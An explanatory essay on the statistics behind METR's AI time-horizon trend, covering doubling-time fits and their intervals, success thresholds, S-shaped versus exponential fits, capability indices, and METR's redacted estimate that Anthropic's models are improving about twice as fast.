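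Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to minutes. An ability scale has no natural unit, so they stretched and shifted it to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The resulting fit had an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be exact. The abilities were visibly closer to METR's published horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons were.

This happens because METR's formula estimates a and b from results on the whole suite. The flat stretch covers only part of the suite, so a/b remains a good measure of overall ability even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The steady rise on METR's chart therefore still holds as a finding about ability, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that it is exponential in METR's units. But the older points can't be read literally, for example as showing the exact length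 in minutes of the tasks a GPT-4-era model could do.

The same problem could return at the top of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep following the straight line for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours. If difficulty levels off again somewhere between a day and a week, horizons will jump when models reach that range, and progress will seem to accelerate suddenly. If difficulty rises more steeply there, progress will seem to stall. Plotting each new task's difficulty against its human time would reveal either problem, but checking that a straight line predicts reasonably well overall won't.

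### Is 50% too low a bar?

METR chose a 50% success rate partly because it is the easiest point to measure, but few employers would accept a programmer who failed at half their tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the level arbitrary and argues that a chart with such a low threshold doesn't address reliability at all. He was responding to alarm over Mythos Preview's result. He argues that the model hadn't "broken" the chart, because there is still plenty of room to improve on the existing tasks at 80% or 95% success.

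Raising the success threshold from 50% to 80% would keep the task suite useful for longer. If the fitted success curve has a slope (b) of 0.6 per doubling of human working time, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of a little over 3 hours. The suite has more tasks around that length, and better measurements of how long they take humans.

METR also publishes an 80% series, which it says rises at about the same rate as the 50% series. METR expects horizons at higher success levels to rise at a similar rate but doesn't try to measure them. By the formula, the invented model with a horizon of about two hours has a 99% horizon of 38 seconds. To measure that, METR would need many tasks that short, and timing people on them is difficult. Faulty tasks would also matter far more, because if one task in fifty is impossible due to a bug, no model can score above 98%.

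The two series look less similar over short periods. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 80% horizons on suite 1.0 of 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 minutes for GPT-5. Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled from 94 minutes to 289, while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. Someone who needed dependable work would have noticed much less progress in those seven months than the famous chart of 50% horizons showed.

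Much of that gap could be noise. The distance between the two horizons depends entirely on b, which METR estimates separately for each model from limited data. Barry's version, which uses one b for all models, predicts new tasks better, which suggests that some of the differences in b aren't real. Under that version the two horizons always grow by the same factor, so Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have tripled as well. But because the formula guarantees this, the matching growth isn't evidence that reliability is keeping pace. That evidence would have to come from more tasks that models complete 80% to 95% of the time.

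A model with a 50% success rate at its horizon mostly works on some tasks and not on others, rather than varying from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 was mostly consistent across attempts at tasks near its horizon, and Nguyen and Fithian's data show the same pattern across the suite, with 83% of results unanimous. This consistency makes the model more useful than a coin toss to someone who can learn which tasks it handles or can easily check the result. It helps much less when a failure looks like a success.

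### How far the scale carries beyond the suite

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. Besides automatic scoring, he cites several differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few make the solver economise on a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Marcus adds that even a two-day task is short compared with the months or years software engineers spend overseeing a project.

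METR concedes most of this. In its own studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR responds that it found similar exponential growth in software and other domains, though from very different starting levels. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

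Human working time predicts task difficulty for AI models better on some kinds of task than on others. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found it only weakly related to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where the relation is weak, a model may solve many eight-hour tasks and fail many ten-minute ones, so a single time horizon describes its abilities poorly. The relation is strong overall on METR's software tasks, which justifies using human time to measure difficulty there.

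METR's chart alone can't show whether the gap between models' time horizons on its test tasks and on messier engineering work is constant or widening. If horizons on messy work stay at a tenth of those on METR's tasks, they are 3.3 doublings behind, or about 13 months at four months per doubling. If the gap is widening, the delay grows with every release.

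## Fitting a trend line to a small number of releases

Converting a gap between two models into months requires a doubling time, which is estimated by fitting a line to a small number of points. METR's January 2026 table lists horizons on suite 1.1 for five models released in 2025. A line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 118 days, with a 95% interval of 76 to 257 days. That interval means the horizon could be growing anywhere from 2.7-fold to 27-fold a year.

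### Least squares on the logarithm

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so the analyst takes the base-2 logarithm of each horizon and fits a line by *least squares*. The fitted line is the one that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points.

Taking logarithms also gives equal percentage errors equal weight in the fit. In raw minutes, a 10% miss is 32 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so after squaring, the first counts 28 times as much as the second.

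| Model | Release (2025) | Days since the first | Horizon (min) | log₂ | Fitted line (min) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | 0 | 60 | 5.91 | 70 | −15% |
| o3 | 16 April | 51 | 121 | 6.92 | 95 | +28% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May | 87 | 101 | 6.66 | 117 | −14% |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 164 | 214 | 7.74 | 184 | +16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 273 | 320 | 8.32 | 350 | −8% |

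Let x be the days and y the logarithms, with averages x̄ = 115 and ȳ = 7.11. The slope of the line is

slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 385.7 / 45,470 ≈ 0.00848 doublings per day

and the doubling time is 1 / 0.00848, or 118 days.

The interval comes from how far the points lie from the line. The squared gaps in log₂ units add up to 0.285. Dividing by 3 (five points, minus the two numbers that define a line) and taking the square root gives a typical gap of 0.31 doublings. Then

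standard error = 0.31 / √45,470 ≈ 0.00144

With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The interval for the slope therefore runs from 0.0039 to 0.0131 doublings per day, or doubling times of 257 to 76 days. The interval for the doubling time is lopsided because doubling time is one divided by the slope, so it grows without limit as the slope approaches zero.

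Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time rises to 136 days and the multiplier to 4.30. The interval for the slope now reaches just below zero, so with only four points the fit can't formally rule out that horizons stopped growing, though few people would believe that after seeing 121, 101, 214 and 320 minutes in a row.

A trend line can have a high R² and still give an imprecise doubling time. The line fitted to five models has an R² of 0.92, meaning that it accounts for 92% of the variation in the logarithms, but its doubling time is uncertain by a factor of more than three.

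### What the interval leaves out

A release affects the slope in proportion to its distance from the average date. Opus 4.5 came out 158 days after that date and contributes 55% of the 45,470 in the formula, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributes another 29%. The doubling time would be 188 days if Opus 4.5's true horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval (170 minutes) and 79 days if it were at the top (729 minutes). Moving Opus 4, which is near the middle of the series, across its whole interval only changes the doubling time from 111 days to 125.

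The calculation treats each horizon as exact. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) says METR's trend regression does the same. The interval still reflects part of the measurement error, because bad luck in one model's runs pushes its point off the line. But it may not reflect an error in the tasks themselves. If the suite's five-hour tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, the newest horizon is too long and the line too steep, yet the points can lie as close to the line as before.

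METR's own intervals for doubling times account for this second kind of error, because METR calculates them from the same random resampling of tasks and runs as its horizon intervals. But METR doesn't resample the models, so its intervals don't show how much the trend depends on which models developers happened to release. The total uncertainty includes both kinds of error, so the range of 76 to 257 days is, if anything, too narrow.

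Adding releases narrows the interval, but covering a longer period narrows it more. With the same scatter, ten evenly spaced releases over the same nine months would narrow it to about 90 to 170 days. Ten releases at the original pace, spread over 20 months, would narrow it to about 104 to 136 days. The longer period helps only if growth stayed steady throughout.

### The choice of window

METR's doubling time shortens each time the starting date moves forward.

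| Releases since | Suite 1.0 | Suite 1.1 | Yearly growth on suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The three measurements overlap, because all three windows end with the same recent models and each later start drops some of the older ones. The 2019 figure for suite 1.1 also mixes scales, because METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and carried over their old results.

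An interval calculated from one window doesn't include the uncertainty about which window to use. For releases since 2023, the interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which excludes both the 196 days estimated from the 2019 window and the 89 days from the 2024 window. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI might speed up its own development, uses the 2023 window because it better matches the period in which researchers have used frontier AI in their work. Its growth rate is 1.93 per year in natural-log units, with a range of 1.57 to 2.36. The 2019 window would have given 1.29 and the 2024 window 2.86, both outside that range. The paper has a good reason for its choice, but the range alone makes the growth rate seem better known than it is.

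The five-model fit can't show which window is right either, because its interval includes 89, 131 and 196 days. Publishing the doubling time for several starting dates, as METR does, lets readers see how much the result depends on the starting date.

The UK AI Security Institute revised its trend for cybersecurity tasks in the same direction, shortening the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. This raises yearly growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Two later models were above even the revised trend. If models are equally likely to fall above or below a correct trend line, two in a row will land above it a quarter of the time, so how far above the line these two were matters more than the fact that both were above it.

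### Which releases are on the chart

Comparing two models is the quickest way to estimate a growth rate, but different pairs can support very different conclusions about 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 give a doubling time of 113 days, close to the fitted line. In the same table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 gives 50 days, GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 gives 188, and o3 to Opus 4 gives a decline.

Many charts show only models that set a record, which favours measurements that happen to be too high. Suppose ten equally capable models come out one after another, and each measurement has a random error of about half a doubling. The highest of the ten measurements will be 0.77 doublings too high on average, so the record rises by about 70% although the models haven't improved. When progress is fast, most records reflect real gains, and this bias mainly lifts the whole line. It makes the line steeper if the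 number of models released grows each year, because the highest measurement in a larger group tends to have a larger error.

In 2025, fitting the line only to models that set a record, rather than to all models, made little difference. METR's table lists time horizons on its old task suite for ten models released between February and November. A line fitted to all ten gives a doubling time of 150 days, and a line fitted to the seven that set a record gives 147 days. Those seven include Claude Opus 4.1, which held the record for two days before GPT-5 came out.

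The choice of models for the worked example mattered more. The example includes only the five of these ten that METR had retested on the new suite by January. On the old suite, those five give a doubling time of 122 days instead of 150. The five left out include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both released late in the year with horizons below the trend. So part of the fast growth in the worked example comes from the selection of models. The difference is within the margin of error, but it can't be seen from the five points alone.

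METR also warns on its time-horizon page that its results aren't a complete record of the most capable models, because it tests only the models it has the capacity to test. By September 2026, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without an estimate.

Because release dates are uneven, a few old models have a lot of influence on the slope of the trend line. Ge and colleagues list the 15 frontier models in METR's series from 2019 to November 2025. Ten came out in 2024 or 2025 and three before 2023. But GPT-2 (2019) and the GPT-3 model davinci-002 (2020) contribute about two thirds of the sum of squared distances from the average date. The 196-day figure therefore depends heavily on how well METR measured two models that could do almost none of its tasks.

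### Models from one developer

The formula for the interval assumes that the points' errors around the line are independent. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes an underlying model, so their errors tend to be correlated. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them leaves 90% of the variance of a single model, compared with 50% for two unrelated models, so the second model adds very little information.

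The worked example shows signs of this, with all three Anthropic models below the trend line and both OpenAI models above it. Taken alone, the Anthropic models fall almost exactly on a line with a doubling time of 113 days. Fitting a separate level for each developer but a single growth rate changes the doubling time to 116 days and narrows the interval to between 97 and 144 days.

That interval shouldn't convince anyone, even though it is much narrower than 76 to 257. The analyst fitted three parameters to five points, and chose the grouping after seeing in the data that it would improve the fit. With so few points, some grouping usually will, whether by developer, by price, or by the half of the year in which the model came out. If the analyst had decided on developer levels beforehand, the narrower interval would deserve more weight, although the fit would still have only two more points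 than parameters.

### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The same problem affects claims that growth sped up on a certain date. An analyst can fit a line on each side of many possible dates and report the date with the biggest change in slope. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Tests of neighbouring dates overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

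A bent line also has more adjustable numbers than a straight one. Even if its two halves must meet, it has four: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend. It would therefore pass very close to almost any five points.

The cleanest remedy is to name the date of a suspected change in the trend first and then wait for new releases. METR's original paper of March 2025 raised the possibility that growth had been faster since 2024, and o3, Opus 4, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 all came out afterwards. Their doubling time is 136 days, with an interval that runs from 67 days to no growth at all, so it is equally compatible with a speed-up and with the old 196 days. Later evidence favours the faster rate. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that METR's November 2026 update finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.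 The update also changed the tasks, so some of the apparent speed-up could come from the new suite.

### Errors that every model shares

All models on the chart take the same tasks, so an error in the human times affects all of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and doubling times. An error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

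As with METR's choice of contractors, an error would change the growth rate only if it differed in proportion between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time robust to the errors he could simulate, but he couldn't test the most worrying one without more data from METR. The people who attempted the harder tasks may have been stronger programmers. If so, METR's times for those tasks are too short by the standards of an average programmer, the newest models' horizons are also too short, and true growth is faster than the chart shows.

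### Release date or end of training

A release date is easy to look up, but it partly reflects business decisions, safety testing and the supply of chips. If developers always released a model 60 days after training it, using the date training ended would move every point left by 60 days and leave the slope unchanged. The slope changes when the delay varies between models. For example, if the delay were 30 days longer for Opus 4.5 than for the other four models, plotting all five by the date training ended would shorten their doubling time from 118 days to 105.

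The delay between the end of a model's training and its release can be long enough to affect the trend line. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had three unreleased models in the autumn of 2026, whose training had ended in July, in August–September and in September–October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that counting unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's recent speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Outsiders rarely know when training ended, so most public curves use release dates. These curves show the progress of models available to the public, and the models developers had internally may have followed a different trend.

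### Exponential or S-shaped?

All these fits assume that the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line. Ge and colleagues, who work at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in February 2026 that an S-shaped curve describes METR's data at least as well. The simplest such curve is the logistic or sigmoid:

h(t) = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here C is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve stops getting steeper and starts to level off. Long before t₀ it is almost the same as the exponential E(t) = C × e^(k(t − t₀)). The exact relation between them is

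h / E = 1 − h / C

When the curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the exponential. The table converts these shortfalls into doublings.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall from the exponential |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 doublings |
| 10% | 0.15 doublings |
| 25% | 0.42 doublings |
| 50% (the inflection point) | 1 doubling |
| 90% | 3.3 doublings |

METR's 95% interval for GPT-5's time horizon is about two doublings wide. With errors that large, an exponential is very hard to tell from a sigmoid until the sigmoid is between a quarter and half of the way to its ceiling. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the horizon can double only once more.

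METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. A simple example shows how large the effect is. Suppose three models come out at equal intervals and the first two have horizons of 50 and 100 minutes. If the third has a horizon of x minutes, the logistic curve through all three has a ceiling of

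C = 10,000 / (200 − x)

If x is 180, the ceiling is 500 minutes, and if x is 195, it is 2,000 minutes. If x is 200, there is no ceiling because the growth is exactly exponential. An 8% increase in x, from 180 to 195, quadruples the ceiling, and METR's measurements are much less precise than that.

The instability is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling. It gives no reason to think that there isn't one.

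### The sigmoid fitted to METR's data

Ge and colleagues fitted a single sigmoid to the 15 frontier models and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that fit is right, growth was already levelling off when they wrote. They don't claim to have proved this, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They say their aim is to show how fragile forecasts based on exponential growth are.

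Ge and colleagues compare the fits mainly by average squared error in minutes. The square root of that average gives a typical error of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in logarithms. Models from before 2024 have little effect on the error in minutes. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute time horizon is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 16 to the sum of squares, while a 20% miss on a 170-minute model adds 1,156. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, one more than the exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the different fitting methods make the comparison unfair.

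Ge and colleagues' case for an early inflection also depended on where the data stopped. On a logarithmic chart, a sigmoid's growth rate has fallen to half its early value by the inflection point. METR's old-suite figures appear to show such a fall. Horizons doubled every 110 days from GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and every 247 days from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the last model in Ge and colleagues' data. But ending the second period with Opus 4.5, released five days later, shortens its doubling time to 137 days, so much of the apparent slowdown depended on a single release. All three doubling times come from comparing endpoints and share the weaknesses of that method.

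Opus 4.5's estimated horizon was also above the fitted ceiling. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The record-holders on either side of the 6 June inflection point, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same suite and added it to its public chart in December, seven weeks before the paper's date. Its interval started at 110 minutes, so that result alone didn't refute the curve. Claude Opus 4.6's result did, because its interval starts above five hours and the change of suite is too small to explain the difference.

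### Two sigmoids multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also propose a more elaborate model, with a reason for expecting growth to slow. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its base ability, which comes from ordinary training, and a boost from *reasoning*, meaning that developers train the model to work through a problem in steps before answering:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

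Base and reasoning each follow their own sigmoid over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted constants. For models without reasoning, the second factor is 1. On this account, base ability was levelling off by late 2024, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 kept the overall curve rising. The fit puts the two inflection points at 21 November 2024 and 6 June 2026.

A theorem about a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points supports the idea. In the theorem's units, each sigmoid adds 1 to the product's growth rate well before its inflection point and nothing well after it. So growth starts at a rate of k, slows each time a sigmoid levels off, and stops after the last one. Exponential growth can continue for longer only if new sigmoids keep being added.

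The evidence that the components are S-shaped is weaker than the fit errors suggest. The typical error is 14 minutes with two sigmoids and 54 with two exponentials. But the version with two exponentials includes METR's curve as a special case, since setting γ₂ to zero leaves a single exponential. If it were fitted to minimise errors in minutes, its typical error would be no higher than METR's 18. Ge and colleagues instead fitted it to the results on individual tasks, with their own statistical assumptions, so the 54 partly reflects the fitting method and can't be used as evidence against exponential growth.

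This model's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off. At METR's old rate of one doubling every 196 days, GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes would have grown to a little over 7 hours by that date. Reasoning was then near its inflection point and could at most double. If base ability had nearly stopped growing, as its earlier inflection point implies, the forecast would level off at around 15 hours.

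Later releases quickly passed the S-shaped forecast. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16 in April, before the forecast was due to flatten. Faisal reports that in November METR put recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a working week and found no break in the exponential trend. Even allowing for wide intervals and the new tasks, both the S-shaped forecast and the seven-month exponential it had followed until July were much too low.

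Ge and colleagues wrote that later data should show which models had forecast better. Their own curves failed that check, but a sigmoid with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point would still fit everything METR has measured. Their explanation could also be kept by adding a third component for whatever drove the gains of 2026. But if researchers can add another component each time growth continues, the model will fit any history. It becomes a forecast only when someone can say in advance when the next component will arrive or the current one will run out.

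## Capability indices and the test for faster growth

METR's time horizons come from a single set of tasks, which the strongest models have nearly exhausted. A capability index combines dozens of benchmarks, so it can cover a longer period and add harder tests as old ones saturate. This makes it useful for testing whether progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses one to estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. There is fairly good evidence for some speed-up, but the size of the increase depends on assumptions that the data can't settle, and its cause is even less certain.

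### How an index joins benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a method from Ho and colleagues, who collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores are missing. To handle this, they use a simple version of *item response theory*, a set of statistical methods that estimate test-takers' ability and test items' difficulty together. Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as one item, whereas Nguyen and Fithian apply the theory to METR's individual tasks.

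Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the S-shaped curve that reverses the logit. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steeper when the tasks are closer in difficulty, because a model that can do half of them then needs only a little more ability to do nearly all. A model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty scores 73% with a slope of 1 and 95% with a slope of 3.

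Overlapping results make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0. An old model is tested only on the first and scores 50%, so its ability is 0. A newer model scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. Its first score implies an ability of 2, and that ability, combined with its second score, implies that the second benchmark has a difficulty of 3. The newest model is tested only on the second and scores 73%, so its ability is 4.

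The comparison between the oldest and newest models depends entirely on the middle model. If its developer had tuned it for the first benchmark and it scored 95% there, the newest model's estimated ability would rise by almost a full unit. In the real data, many models connect the benchmarks, so such errors partly cancel. Ho and colleagues also drop any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. But some of their scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so the index has the same problems as direct comparisons of those scores.

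Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, which shows that they are difficult but not how difficult. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can also distort a test for faster growth, because the first models to do reasonably well on it will look more able than they are.

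### What fixes the scale

Different sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes can produce the same predicted scores in this formula. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by giving one benchmark, a common-sense reasoning test called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI rescales these values for the published ECI.

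A different anchor would change the number of points gained per year but not the ratio between two growth rates, since both rates would change by the same factor. The ratio is therefore the natural measure of a speed-up. It is also easier to compare across indices whose points may differ in size, such as the ECI and Anthropic's version, the AECI. Kinniment and colleagues include another index, the MCI, in METR's November 2026 update.

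The ratio does change if an assumption stretches the top of the scale more than the middle. Lewis's warning that equal gaps in points may not be equal gains in ability applies here, and it matters a great deal for METR's estimate.

Ho and colleagues found that the ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To give the units some meaning, they fitted a conversion to METR's time horizons:

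horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The conversion has an R² of 0.85. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, while METR measured 138 minutes on its old suite. A gain of 0.55 units in a year multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so steady growth on the index corresponds to a doubling time of 4.1 months. Ho and colleagues give about 5 months in their main text and about 4 in a footnote. If the index started rising twice as fast, the doubling time would halve.

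The conversion links one set of tests to another and may not hold for work outside them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that time-horizon forecasts based on ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of the real research tasks AI can do.

### What the index hides about engineering

A single overall score can't show that a model is better at one kind of work than another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. Ho and colleagues see this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and less for images than Google DeepMind does.

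The index will therefore rank some models too high or too low for someone who cares only about engineering, and its trend may also be misleading. If a developer shifts its effort from images to code, its models can improve much faster at engineering while the index rises at its usual rate. A model's score can also rise because it improved at science questions, which may not help it fix bugs.

Building the index from coding benchmarks alone would address this but leave fewer results to connect the models. A single coding benchmark can also predict performance on closely related work less accurately than the general index does. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted METR's time horizons so poorly that the R² on held-out models was negative, which means that guessing the average would have been more accurate.

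### Testing for a change of pace

Epoch AI found that the best score on the ECI began rising faster in April 2024. From then until December 2025, it rose by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

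The usual way to test for such a change is to fit a line with one bend. If the bend is at time τ and the index stands at c on that date, then

before the bend: index = c + s₁ × (t − τ)

after the bend: index = c + s₂ × (t − τ)

The result is the ratio s₂ / s₁. A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change. If the 95% interval for the ratio lies above 1, the errors included in that interval are unlikely to explain the speed-up by themselves.

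The interval for the ratio tends to extend further upwards than downwards because the earlier slope is in the denominator, so a poorly measured earlier slope can make the speed-up look much larger than it is. Suppose the index rose by about 13 points a year before the bend, with a range of 10 to 16, and by 26 points a year after it. The ratio is 2, but it could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 2.6.

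The date of the bend matters too. Suppose the newest model came out T years after the bend and has a score that the old line would have reached g years later. The model then made T + g years of old-style progress in T years, so

ratio = 1 + g / T

The table applies this to a model that is 0.9 years, or about 11 months, ahead of the old line.

| Bend placed before the newest model by | Ratio of the slopes |
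|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.9 |
| 9 months | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 2.8 |

The data and the lead are the same in every row. A full fit, which uses all the models rather than only the last one, is also sensitive to the date for the same reason. "Eleven months ahead of the old trend" is therefore a more reliable claim than "1.9 times as fast", especially if the analyst chose the date after seeing the scores.

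### A jump or a bend

Anthropic's spring 2026 models show how hard it is to recognise a change of pace when it starts. Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rises by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month ahead and within the error bars.

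A ratio calculated from Mythos Preview alone would be almost meaningless. The old line rises by about 2.3 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Mythos Preview gained about 8.1 points in that time, which is 3.6 times the old pace, but one model is too little evidence to conclude that progress had more than tripled.

A trend fitted to frontier models excludes Opus 4.7, because Mythos Preview had already scored higher. Opus 4.7's ordinary result is still weak evidence against a general speed-up. Faster research ought to help all of a company's new models, but developers don't aim for the highest possible score with every release.

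Later models should stay about five months ahead of the old trend line if the jump was a one-off, but their lead should keep growing if progress has sped up for good. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), thezvi writes that results from public models are still consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The evidence against this comes from models that Anthropic hadn't released.

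### METR's access to Anthropic

METR saw the scores of those models. Its staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort equivalent to about two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and received internal data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency, code output and the use of AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it had to rely on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

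METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that it had relied on hidden evidence but not what that evidence was.

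Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

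The arrangement raises some questions about independence. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

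None of this suggests that METR was looking for a large speed-up. According to thezvi, the team hadn't expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times the old pace this year. The more serious problem is that nobody outside METR can check how it weighed the hidden evidence.

### How firm is the factor of 1.9?

METR found in its main analysis that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table lists this figure alongside the other estimates that thezvi, Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report.

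| Estimate | Ratio to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR staff's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise them) |

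The estimates don't count as independent confirmation because they mostly use the same index and many of the same models. The rise from 1.5 to 1.9 in the first three rows also doesn't show that the speed-up grew over the autumn, because the set of models changed between rows.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also depends on one assumption about how difficulty is distributed among a benchmark's tasks. Under other assumptions the ratio could be from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

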